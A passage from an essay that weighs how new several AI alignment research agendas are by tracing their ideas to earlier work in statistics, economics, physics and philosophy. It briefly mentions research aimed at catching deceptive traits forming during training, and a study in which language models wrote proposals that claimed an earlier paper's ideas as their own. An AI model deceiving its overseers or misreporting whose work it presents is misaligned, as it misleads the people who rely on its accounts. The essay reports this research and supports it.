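These distinctions can be turned into three thresholds for an earlier source:

- **Same theme.** The source deals with the same broad subject. An adumbration is enough.
- **Same question, similar answer.** The source asks what the agenda asks and answers it in a similar way. This is roughly Merton's anticipation.
- **Same result or construction.** The source contains the same theorem, definition, algorithm or finding.

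| Earlier source and later work | Same theme | Same question, similar answer | Same result or construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maupertuis and Mendel | Yes | No | No |
| Aristarchus and Copernicus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Babylonian astronomers and Tai | No | No | Yes |
| Calculus textbooks and Tai | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row shows that a source can meet the last threshold but fail the others, because people can build the same thing for an unrelated purpose. This often happens with mathematical tools, so it matters which part of an agenda is being compared. In the records below, a source meets the second threshold for the problem if it addresses the same question, for the approach if it gives a similar answer, and for the machinery if its machinery does a similar job. For the agenda as a whole, a single source must supply both the question and the answer. To meet the third threshold for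 the problem, a source must contain the same precise statement of it.

### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant presented finite factored sets in May 2021. The usual method of reasoning about causes, which Judea Pearl and others developed from the 1980s, represents causes as arrows between variables, and somebody has to list those variables first. Pearl and Thomas Verma showed in 1991 that knowing which variables are independent of each other narrows down where the arrows can go.

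Garrabrant starts instead with a set of possible worlds and treats every way of dividing them into groups as a variable. For example, if there are four worlds, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, *X* could be the first digit, *Y* the second, and *Z* whether the digits differ. A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each picks out exactly one world. Any two of *X*, *Y* and *Z* form a factorisation. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine its own. One variable comes before another if the second's history contains every factor in the first's and at least one more.

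Suppose that the four worlds have probabilities of 1, 9, 81 and 9 per cent. *X* is 1 with a probability of 90 per cent, the digits differ with a probability of 90 per cent, and both happen with a probability of 81 per cent, which is 90 per cent of 90 per cent. The probabilities of the other combinations multiply in the same way, so *X* and *Z* are independent, but *X* and *Y* are not. With only *X* and *Y* on the list, the standard method detects a correlation but can't determine which came first.

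Garrabrant's method can infer that *X* came before *Y*. If the independence of *X* and *Z* is no coincidence, their histories share no factors. *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so every factor in the history of *X* must also be in the history of *Y* or *Z*. None of them is in the history of *Z*, so they are all in the history of *Y*. By the same reasoning, the history of *Y* also includes the history of *Z*. The history of *Y* therefore contains all of the history of *X* and more, which means that *X* came before *Y*. Garrabrant's main theorem connects histories to data in general. Two variables have histories that share no factors exactly when the variables are independent in every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent. A version of the theorem also covers conditional independence.

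Commenters on Casper's essay disputed whether finite factored sets were new. A critic wrote that they seemed to be reinventing causal representation learning, the attempt to learn causal variables from raw data such as images, and cited a 2021 survey led by Bernhard Schölkopf. Another reader asked which page of the survey contained Garrabrant's theory. The critic answered that none did, and claimed only that both groups were asking how to study causes without a given list of variables. The other reader replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and explicitly extended it, and that the survey posed the problem of finding the variables without solving it.

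By the end, the critic was claiming that the question was shared, not that the answers were similar, so the two readers disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic also expected little novelty from people who hadn't read the work of the hundreds of researchers studying the same question. That expectation is a fair reason to search harder for a precedent, but it doesn't show that one exists.

The survey appeared a few months before Garrabrant's talk, so it is too late to be a pre-2019 root. One better candidate is the 2015 work of Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, who asked how to construct a cause from raw pixels. They also treated a variable as a way of dividing up the possibilities, and used some experiments to help group images that had the same effect.

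Schölkopf's own earlier work is an even closer match. In 2010 Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Schölkopf showed how to find the direction of causation between two discrete variables by checking whether one equals a function of the other plus independent noise. In the example above, *Y* equals *X* plus *Z* if 1 + 1 counts as 0, so *Z* is the noise and their method also puts *X* first. Their method covers the two-variable example but not the general theory, which doesn't require any variable to be noise.

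Garrabrant also ran a search that didn't depend on vocabulary. He counted the factorisations of sets of different sizes and looked up the numbers in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, but the sequence wasn't there. This is better evidence of novelty than failing to find a phrase, because somebody who had studied the same objects under another name would probably have counted them.

Still older sources have similar themes. *Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski in 2018, discusses agents that have to model a world they are part of. In work published in 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to derive the direction of time from statistical relations.

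| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2021 | Reason about time and cause without a given list of variables | Infer what came first from which variables are independent | Factorisations and histories |
| Same theme | In alignment, *Embedded Agency*, 2018; outside it, Reichenbach, 1956 | Reichenbach, 1956 | Pearl's causal graphs, 1980s |
| Same question, similar answer | Chalupka and colleagues, 2015 | Pearl and Verma, 1991; Peters and colleagues, 2010 | Pearl's causal graphs, 1980s |
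| Same result or construction | None found | Peters and colleagues, 2010, for the two-variable example only | None found in the encyclopedia of sequences or the sources compared here |
| Did the author know it? | Yes for *Embedded Agency*, unclear for the others | Yes for Pearl, unclear for the others | Yes |
| What remains | Nothing | Comparing all possible variables, not only listed ones | The definitions and the main theorem |

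No single source supplies both the question and a similar answer, so the agenda as a whole meets only the first threshold.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme is much closer to its predecessors. In 2020 he defined an abstraction as a summary of one part of the world that keeps all the information relevant to things far away. For example, someone outside a sealed tank of gas can use its temperature and pressure, but not the positions of its molecules. If many kinds of mind can learn only such summaries, people might recognise their own concepts inside an AI system.

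*f*(*X*) is a good summary of *X* if *P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*)) for the distant things *Y*. The statistician Ronald Fisher described almost the same thing in 1922 and called it a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on an unknown quantity. If we toss a coin of unknown bias 100 times, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses tells us nothing more about the bias. Replacing the unknown quantity with the distant things *Y* turns Fisher's definition into Wentworth's, so the mathematics meets the third threshold. Wentworth knew the older theory by 2021 at the latest, when he published a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result from the 1930s about when a summary can stay small however much data comes in. The natural label for this part of his work is therefore importation.

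Wentworth and David Lorell later used a more demanding definition, the *natural latent*. For two parts of the world, *X* and *Y*, a natural latent is a quantity that can be worked out from either part alone, and *X* and *Y* are independent once its value is known. If *X* and *Y* each consist of one private random bit and one bit they share, the shared bit is a natural latent.

Information theorists had studied both conditions separately. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much of the information in two variables can be determined from either one alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked for the least information that makes the two variables independent once it is known. Both measures of *common information* equal one bit in the shared-bit example, but they usually differ. If *Y* is a copy of a fair random bit *X* with a 10 per cent error rate, the first measure is zero and the second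 is about 0.87 bits, so there is no exact natural latent.

The main attraction of natural latents is that they guarantee translation between minds. Suppose one mind uses a natural latent *L*, and another uses a different quantity *M* that also makes *X* and *Y* independent. *L* can be worked out from *X* alone and from *Y* alone. Since *X* and *Y* are independent given *M*, *L* must be independent of itself given *M*. Only a constant is independent of itself, so *M* fixes the value of *L*, and the second mind already has the first one's concept. The same argument shows that Gács and Körner's measure can never exceed Wyner's. The exact case was therefore available in the 1970s, although nobody then used it to compare concepts. Wentworth and Lorell added a version for conditions that hold only approximately, which a real application would need.

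The problem also has earlier roots in philosophy and machine learning. Philosophers have long asked why some categories, or *natural kinds*, are better than others for making predictions. John Stuart Mill discussed them in 1843. From the 1980s, Richard Boyd argued that a kind such as a biological species is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, so someone who observes a few of them can infer the rest. Boyd's account answers much the same question in prose, and it too locates the source of good categories in the world rather than in the observer. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues tested whether neural networks with different starting points learn the same features, and found that only some features recurred.

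In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They distinguished the claim that most minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that abstractions consist of information the world stores redundantly, in many places. They found that the theorems then available didn't establish the main claims, partly because they applied only in infinite limits, and they criticised the programme for engaging too little with existing research. Their distinction helps in judging novelty because Boyd anticipated the first claim more closely than the second.

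| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2020 | Find out whether different minds share concepts | Define a concept by the information that matters far away | Summaries that leave distant predictions unchanged |
| Same theme | In alignment, ontological crises, 2011; outside it, Mill, 1843 | Temperature and pressure in the physics of gases, 19th century | Sufficient statistics, 1922 |
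| Same question, similar answer | Boyd, 1980s; Li and colleagues, 2015 | Boyd, 1980s, in prose | Sufficient statistics, 1922 |
| Same result or construction | None found | None found | Sufficient statistics, 1922; for exact natural latents, common information, 1973 and 1975 |
| Did the author know it? | Unclear | Yes for the physics, unclear for Boyd | Yes for sufficient statistics by 2021, unclear for common information |
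| What remains | The use in alignment | A mathematical form for the claim about minds | Approximate natural latents, added later |

Boyd asked the question and gave a similar answer, so the agenda as a whole meets the second threshold. Someone who thinks Boyd's answer is too different to count because it lacks mathematics would say the agenda meets only the first.

### Heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC began the agenda on heuristic arguments in November 2022 with *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They wanted a way to estimate a quantity when no proof is available, and to improve the estimate as people point out things that were left out. The default is to treat two events as independent until somebody gives a reason not to.

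Suppose two detectors in a neural network each respond to one input in 1,000. The default estimate is that both respond to the same input one time in a million. If someone shows that they partly depend on the same feature, so that the second responds to half the inputs that trigger the first, the estimate rises to one in 2,000. ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the chance of failures too rare to turn up in testing, and to notice when a network behaves as usual for an unusual reason.

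Number theorists have reasoned like this for a century. About one number in 13.8 is prime near a million. If the chances were independent, a number *n* and its neighbour *n* + 2 would both be prime about once in 191 cases. But *n* + 2 is odd whenever *n* is, which doubles the estimate. The chance that 3 divides neither number would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 under independence, but it is actually 1/3, so the estimate must also be multiplied by 3/4. Similar corrections for all the larger primes bring the total factor to about 1.32, which raises the estimate to one case in 145. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a formula with this factor in 1923, and it fits the known primes very well.

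Christiano and his co-authors used examples of this kind and presented their work as an attempt to formalise them, so they imported the approach from number theory rather than rediscovering it. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a related but more general idea. It recommends the probability distribution that fits the evidence and assumes the least beyond it. If the evidence gives only the separate probabilities of two events, that distribution treats the events as independent.

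The closest source within alignment is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, and treats those probabilities as prices in a market. The prices must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if a logical inductor can find no better pattern in the digits of π, it will learn to give each possible value of a far-off digit a probability of about one in ten.

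Both programmes assign reasonable numbers to unsettled mathematical questions. A logical inductor improves by running longer and learning from many related statements, and its probabilities needn't come with reasons. ARC's *heuristic estimator* instead takes a particular quantity and a list of arguments about it, and should change its answer only because of information in those arguments. ARC needs the arguments because they are supposed to explain the network's behaviour. Logical induction therefore meets the second threshold for at least the mathematical half of the problem, but not for the approach. Christiano knew this line of work, having written about probabilities for unproved mathematics in a 2014 report for MIRI.

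| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2022 | Estimate quantities, such as a network's rate of failure, without a proof | Presume independence and correct the estimate when an argument shows a connection | A heuristic estimator, and conditions it should satisfy |
| Same theme | In alignment, Christiano's report for MIRI, 2014 | Hardy and Littlewood, 1923 | Maximum entropy, 1957; in alignment, logical induction, 2016 |
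| Same question, similar answer | Logical induction, 2016, for mathematics but not networks | Hardy and Littlewood, 1923 | Maximum entropy, 1957, in part |
| Same result or construction | None found | Hardy and Littlewood, 1923, for particular questions about primes | None found in the sources compared here |
| Did the authors know it? | Yes | Yes | Yes for logical induction, unclear for maximum entropy |
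| What remains | The application to neural networks | A general procedure in place of case-by-case judgement | The estimator as a formal object |

As with finite factored sets, the question and the answer come from different sources, so the agenda as a whole stays at the first threshold. The last entry under machinery needs a qualification, because in 2022 the new part of the agenda was a specification for a tool that nobody had yet built. Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed properties that a heuristic estimator should have, showed that no existing candidate had them all, and left finding one that did as an open problem.

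## Judging agendas imported from another discipline

Heuristic arguments and natural abstractions both use tools knowingly borrowed from other disciplines. Infra-Bayesianism, developmental interpretability and computational mechanics for interpretability depend on borrowing even more, because the central mathematics of each comes from a literature more than a decade older than the agenda. People can agree on all the dates and still disagree about whether such an agenda is new.

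Some would call an imported agenda new because nobody in alignment had the theory before. Somebody had to notice that the theory applied, learn it and show colleagues how to use it, and until then the field could not ask certain questions. Others would say that the theory has roots from before 2019 and only its use in alignment is recent, so calling the agenda new confuses when an idea reached the field with when it originated.

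Whether an imported agenda counts as new depends on how much the importers had to build before the theory was useful in alignment, which varies from case to case. A general rule that a theory is new if nobody in the field knows it would make novelty depend on who belongs to the field. If a statistician who had known the theory for twenty years took a job in alignment, it would stop being new that day, even though the theory itself hadn't changed. A general rule that a theory taken from another discipline is never new would disqualify even general relativity, because Einstein took its geometry from nineteenth-century mathematicians.

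### Carrying over, adapting and blending

Organisation theorists have argued about borrowing for decades because they take so many theories from psychology, sociology and economics. *Borrowing concepts in organization theory* (Whetten, Felin and King, 2009) distinguishes borrowing across contexts from borrowing across levels. Using a theory of social movements to explain change inside a company is borrowing across contexts. Using a theory of personal identity to explain a company's identity is borrowing across levels, because it moves the theory from one person to a group, where it is less obvious that it still makes sense.

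Oswick, Fleming and Hanlon (2011), in *From Borrowing to Blending*, asked why their field had so few original and radical theories, and pointed to its reliance on one-way borrowing. Scholars take a theory from another field, apply it to questions in their own, and eventually treat it as theirs. To counter this, they recommend "conceptual blending", in which scholars carry the comparison in both directions and pay attention to where the analogy fails.

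An imported tool can be unchanged, adapted or blended with the field that imports it. If it is unchanged, an expert from the source discipline would learn nothing new about the tool from the importers' work. If it is adapted, the importers had to drop an assumption, prove a further result or find a way to measure something before it worked. If it is blended, the source discipline changes too, because the new use gives its researchers a reason to revise the theory.

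Tams (2010), in *On the Appropriateness of Theory Borrowing in IS*, gives an example of adaptation in information systems, a field that produced only four of the more than fifty theories on a standard list. The resource-based view of the firm holds that a company gains an advantage from valuable resources that its rivals lack. The theory treated each resource as acting alone. Researchers who applied it to computers noticed that any rival can buy a computer, so a computer helps a company mainly in combination with its other resources. They added interactions between resources to the theory, and Tams counts this as a contribution back to management research, which makes it at least a partial blend. Full blends are probably rare, since *Maximizing the impact of organization science* (2009) describes work that redraws disciplinary boundaries as infrequent.

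Tams also lists seven questions for borrowers, including which elements of a theory change when it moves and whether the source discipline had itself borrowed the theory. The latter question helps date an idea, since the book an agenda cites may not be where the idea began. Post, Wickert and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Interdisciplinary Research*, add that a theory from a remote discipline may bring more original insights, but its relevance is harder to show, and an imported measure may no longer measure the same thing.

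### The remainder test

The following test shows how much an agenda adds to what it borrowed:

1. Credit the source. Write down everything relevant that the earlier theory establishes, including parts that the agenda doesn't mention.
2. List what the agenda adds, item by item. An addition might be a theorem, an algorithm, a measurement or an experimental finding.
3. Check each addition against the same source, and cross out whatever is already there.

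If nothing is left, the importers brought the tool over unchanged. The third step is easy to skip because an author who has just credited the source seems to have dealt with it already. Tai's claim about unequal gaps between readings fails at this step, since the trapezoidal rule had always allowed them. An addition that passes may still appear in some other source, so the test sets only an upper limit on what is new.

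A study of research proposals suggests that having the source at hand does not ensure proper credit. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write proposals around existing techniques and gave them an excerpt from the paper that established each one. They give the example of a system that searches for outside information only when its confidence is low. A proposal can legitimately use that trigger if its writer credits the earlier paper and explains what else the project will investigate.

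Human annotators examined 175 of these proposals and found that 137 identified the earlier paper as relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the technique. In 71 proposals, some further distinction was presented as the model's own contribution. The earlier paper already contained that distinction in 37 cases, the distinction was missing from the paper in 24, and the annotators could not settle the other ten.

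The subjects were models from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, so we can infer little from the proportions about how often human researchers make these mistakes. Researchers usually read more than an excerpt, but their careers depend on looking original. The count of 37 may also be slightly unfair to the models, because the annotators could consult parts of the paper outside the excerpt.

Du and colleagues then compared three methods of repairing proposals that gave too little credit, testing each on the same 240 proposals. When a model revised the text without further help, annotators judged 11.7 per cent of the repairs successful. When it also received the earlier paper and a statement of what that paper had established, the figure rose to 39.1 per cent. It reached 72.2 per cent with RINI, a procedure that uses the same evidence but first links each claim to a passage in the paper and checks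 any remaining distinction against it. RINI also restricts the model to four small edits, so the checking may not explain all of the improvement.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Economists had a reason to use sets of probabilities long before anyone applied them to AI. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, illustrate this reason with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on black to a bet on red, but when yellow also wins either bet, they typically prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability distribution explains both choices, because the first requires black to be more likely than red and the second requires the opposite.

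In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that such choices can still follow a rule. They represented a person's uncertainty by a convex set *C* of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The value of an option *f* is its expected utility under the least favourable member:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*)]

Suppose *C* contains every distribution in which black has a probability of 1/3 and red has one between 1/4 and 5/12. At worst, a bet on black is worth 1/3 and a bet on red is worth 1/4. If yellow also wins, the bet on black is worth 7/12 at worst, while the bet on red is worth 2/3 whatever the proportions. Black is therefore the better choice in the first case and red in the second, which matches what people typically choose. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, including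 a dislike of uncertainty, chooses as if they had such a set. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of *imprecise probability*, based on the highest price someone would be willing to pay for each gamble.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, brought these ideas to learning agents in 2020. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For example, it might require every even-numbered bit in a sequence to be zero but allow any pattern in the odd-numbered bits. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too. If those probabilities are wrong, the agent may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, as Kosoy explained in an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). If even one of an infra-Bayesian agent's sets contains the truth, the agent is guaranteed at least the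 worst-case value for that set.

Learning requires an update rule, and the obvious one, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, can make people abandon their plans. Suppose someone plans to bet on red in the game where yellow also wins, and then learns that the ball is not yellow. After this update, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The worst-case probability is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red, so they switch to black, although they had foreseen this situation.

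Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, prevent such reversals by recording what the plan would have earned in the cases that didn't happen. They replace each distribution with an *a-measure*, made up of a distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset *b*. An option with payoff *f* is then worth λE<sub>μ</sub>[*f*] + *b*. In the urn, the offset is the probability of yellow, since yellow would have won. A bet on red is still worth 2/3 and a bet on black still 7/12 at worst, so the original plan is still the better one, and rescaling the values afterwards doesn't change their order.

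The second step of the remainder test is easy here because Kosoy told Filan about three contributions: the update rule, the connection to reinforcement learning, and the treatment of problems in which something predicts the agent's choice.

The update rule is mostly not new. Kosoy admitted that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent one, in a paper that the notes to *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* identify as *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). In that paper, a person who learns that an event has happened compares complete plans that differ only within the event, which has the same effect as keeping an offset. Kosoy and Appel's a-measures are a new mathematical form for this idea. Hanany and Klibanoff also found rules that avoid reversals, but their rules use the choice at hand to select which distributions to update.

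The connection to reinforcement learning is new relative to the 1989 paper, which is about single choices and has no learning in it. Other work makes the connection somewhat less new. Since 2005, researchers on robust Markov decision processes have planned for the worst case over a set of possible environments, and in 2017 Kosoy showed how a forecaster could learn which of several convex sets contains the truth. However, the robust planners mostly took the set as given, and Kosoy's forecaster only predicted. Infra-Bayesianism combines learning with action and aims for bounds on regret. Kosoy called making the connection to reinforcement learning "our main novelty" in an earlier interview with Filan (2021).

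The third contribution concerns Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have discussed since 1969. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing a thousand dollars, untouched. Infra-Bayesianism handles the problem with the Nirvana trick. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction, and receives an infinite reward in any environment where its choice contradicts the prediction. The worst case is then always an environment where the prediction is correct. Taking only the closed box is therefore worth a million dollars and taking both is worth a thousand, so the agent takes only the closed box. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares described in 2017, already recommended the same choice, but the Nirvana trick isn't in the economists' papers.

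Kosoy's theory has since produced more conventional results. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. In her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each machine has an unknown set of distributions, and an adversary chooses one from it each round. The paper gives an algorithm with an upper bound on its regret and shows that some regret is unavoidable in particular cases. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites the 2025 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of that paper and a 2026 conference paper by Kosoy on ambiguous online learning.

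Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, for simple decisions in which the environment has no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an uncertain environment and took one box in Newcomb's problem. These are toy settings, but the learner had to represent an infinite set of a-measures by its corner points, a practical step that Walley's theory alone would not have supplied.

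| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2020 | Guarantee good behaviour when no hypothesis fully describes the world | Learn partial descriptions and choose the policy with the best worst case | Sets of a-measures |
| Earliest source in alignment | Kosoy on forecasting, 2017 | Kosoy, 2017, for forecasting only | Convex sets of distributions, Kosoy, 2017 |
| Earliest source outside alignment | Robust Markov decision processes, 2005, in part | Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989, for single choices | Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989; Walley, 1991; the update rule, 1993 |
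| Did the authors know it? | Yes for Kosoy's own work, unclear for robust planning | Yes for the general idea | Yes for imprecise probability, unclear for the update rule |
| What remains | Nothing | Learning and acting with worst-case guarantees | The a-measure form and the Nirvana trick |

Kosoy told Filan that she had not read much about imprecise probability when she had the idea, and had probably just heard of it in general terms. She imported the basic idea but may have rediscovered some details, including the update rule. The agenda as a whole is a fairly substantial adaptation.

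### Developmental interpretability

Statisticians traditionally measure a model's complexity by counting its parameters. The count is a good guide only if different parameter settings produce different predictions, and in neural networks they often don't. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. It has two parameters, but its predictions depend only on their product. If the correct output is the same as the input, any two weights whose product is 1 will work, such as 2 and 1/2 or 4 and 1/4.

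The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for such models from around 2000 and set it out in a 2009 book. He used algebraic geometry to study how many settings are nearly as good as the best one. The share of settings whose loss, or error, is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If both weights mattered separately, λ would be 1, and making ε a hundred times smaller would leave a hundredth as many settings. In the tiny network λ is 1/2, so a tenth remain. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, in the sense that more settings are nearly as good.

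Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner with *n* examples trades accuracy against simplicity. To a first approximation, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

*nL* + λ log *n*

where *L* is the solution's average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a learning coefficient of 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.01 and a coefficient of 30. With 10,000 examples, the simple one scores 292 and the complicated one 376, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 40,000 examples the scores are 906 and 718, and the preference has switched. Such a switch is a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

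Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden proposed developmental interpretability in 2023. They wanted to find the transitions that occur during a network's training and use them to locate the structures that form inside it. Gavin summarised the reasoning as being that intervening at the end of training may be hopeless, so it would be better to catch deceptiveness and other dangerous traits as they appear. He estimated that about ten people were working on this.

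Watanabe's theory already includes the idea that a learner can suddenly move from one kind of solution to another, so that idea fails the remainder test, though it may look like the agenda's main contribution. The agenda's method of measurement does better on this test. Watanabe had shown in 2013 how to estimate a learning coefficient by sampling, but his coefficient described a whole model. Edmund Lau and colleagues (2023) defined a *local* learning coefficient for a single trained network. They estimate it by sampling parameter settings close to the network's own, measuring the average rise in loss, and multiplying that rise by *n*/log *n*. The formula is close to Watanabe's, but restricting it to a neighbourhood lets researchers follow one network through training.

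Most of what remains concerns the stages of training. Watanabe's transitions happen as a Bayesian learner sees more data, whereas engineers train a network by making many small adjustments to one set of weights. His theorems don't guarantee that the second process goes through the same transitions. In 2023 Zhongtian Chen and colleagues compared the two processes in a toy network small enough to analyse by hand, and found that the same few geometric arrangements of features shaped both. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then tracked the local learning coefficient in a small language model and divided its training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, and later formed the parts of the induction heads that continue repeated patterns.

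This is evidence that the coefficient detects real changes, at least in small models. There was already evidence that networks learn in stages. Andrew Saxe and colleagues proved in 2013 that simplified linear networks learn in sudden steps separated by plateaus. In November 2018 Naomi Saphra and Adam Lopez reported that a language model acquired parts of speech early in training and information about topic more gradually. Their paper meets the test for the approach because it gives a similar answer to the same question, but it doesn't discuss deceptive AI or use Watanabe's geometry.

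More recent work relies less on the coefficient alone. In 2025 Garrett Baker and colleagues measured *susceptibilities*, or how strongly each component of a small language model responds to a slight change in the data. The concept comes from statistical physics, making it the agenda's second import. In January 2026 George Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities in reverse, to choose changes to the training data that would speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit. If that works in large models, developers could influence which structures form as well as observe them, and that would go well beyond anything in Watanabe's book.

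| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2023 | Catch dangerous traits while they are forming | Divide training into stages and interpret what changes in each | The learning coefficient, soon in a local form |
| Earliest source in alignment | None found in the sources compared here | None found in the sources compared here | None found in the sources compared here |
| Earliest source outside alignment | None found in the sources compared here | Saxe and colleagues, 2013; Saphra and Lopez, 2018 | Watanabe, from around 2000 |
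| Did the authors know it? | – | Unclear | Yes |
| What remains | The focus on dangerous traits | Using the geometry of the loss to find the stages | The local coefficient, and estimates of it during training |

An entry of "none found" under the problem depends on describing the problem narrowly. Many people worried about deceptive AI before 2019, so a judge who described the problem more broadly would call it old. Only the more specific aim of catching deception during training has no match here. The machinery is less ambiguous, because Lau and colleagues had to adapt Watanabe's theory before anyone could apply it to a particular network.

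### Computational mechanics

Computational mechanics began in physics, with a 1989 paper by James Crutchfield and Karl Young on measuring the complexity of a process from its output. Its central idea is to treat two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions about the future. Each group of equivalent histories is a *causal state*.

Suppose a machine prints zeros and ones. After a zero it prints either symbol with equal probability, but after a one it always prints a zero. An observer needs to remember only the last symbol to predict what comes next as well as possible, so there are two causal states. The last symbol is a zero two-thirds of the time, so the observer has to store about 0.92 bits on average. In 2001 Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that any summary of the past that predicts as well as possible must distinguish at least the causal states. Causal states are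 thus a kind of sufficient statistic, the tool from Fisher that work on natural abstractions also uses.

Often the observer can't tell which internal state the machine is in. If there are three possible states, the observer's belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Every new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The mathematician David Blackwell analysed beliefs of this kind in 1957, and researchers in computational mechanics were plotting their geometry well before 2024.

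Adam Shai, Sarah Marzen, Lucas Teixeira, Gietelink Oldenziel and Paul Riechers looked for these beliefs inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. Shai posted the result in April 2024, and a paper followed in May. They generated sequences from a machine with three hidden states, calculated the fractal formed by an ideal observer's beliefs, and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. They then searched for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, and found that the activity plotted through this map showed the fractal.

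A second experiment tested whether the transformer represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol. The machine prints two random bits, then a third that shows whether the first two differed, and repeats. The second bit doesn't depend on the first, so remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer still distinguished such situations. The ideal observer's geometry was spread over several layers and became visible only when they combined those layers.

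In the remainder test, computational mechanics gets credit for the beliefs, their geometry and the proof that an ideal predictor must distinguish causal states. Given that proof, it was to be expected that an accurate network would contain information about those states in some form. The remainder is the finding that a trained transformer holds this information in a form that a linear map can recover, with distances between beliefs roughly preserved. This finding about networks doesn't follow from any theorem about ideal prediction.

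Work from psychology comes closer to that of Shai and colleagues. In 1989, the same year as Crutchfield and Young's paper, Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained a small recurrent network to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a simple grammar. When the network had only the minimum number of internal units it needed, their patterns of activity came to correspond to the grammar's states. The three psychologists therefore asked what a predictor represents about the source of its data, and gave a similar answer. But they lacked the theory that let Shai and colleagues calculate an elaborate geometry before looking for it, and they had no case where the observer remains uncertain.

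Later work examined how transformers produce this geometry. An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes many symbols in parallel. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found that attention, the component that moves information between positions in the text, carries out a restricted version of the update that suits parallel processing. In 2026 Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data made up of several independent processes, and the transformers learned a separate belief about each process instead of a joint belief about all of them. Five processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten.

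| | Problem | Approach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text, 2024 | Find out what a model represents about the source of its data | Calculate an ideal observer's beliefs and look for them in the network | Causal states and the geometry of beliefs |
| Earliest source in alignment | Ontological crises, 2011, as a theme only | None found in the sources compared here | None found in the sources compared here |
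| Earliest source outside alignment | Cleeremans and colleagues, 1989 | Cleeremans and colleagues, 1989, for a simple grammar | Blackwell, 1957; Crutchfield and Young, 1989 |
| Did the authors know it? | Unclear | Unclear | Yes for Crutchfield and Young, unclear for Blackwell |
| What remains | The use in alignment | Predicting a detailed geometry before looking for it | Nothing in the first text |

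This agenda has required less adaptation than the other two. Marzen and Riechers had both worked on computational mechanics with Crutchfield, and the theory needed little alteration before they could apply it to a transformer, so almost everything new in the 2024 work is experimental. The harder adaptation is still ahead, because the researchers could calculate the correct beliefs in advance only by building the machine that produced the data. Nobody has such a machine for human language. Checking a large model's beliefs with this method will therefore require a way to infer the structure of the source, which the original theory provides only for much simpler processes.

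## Judging agendas built by combining older parts

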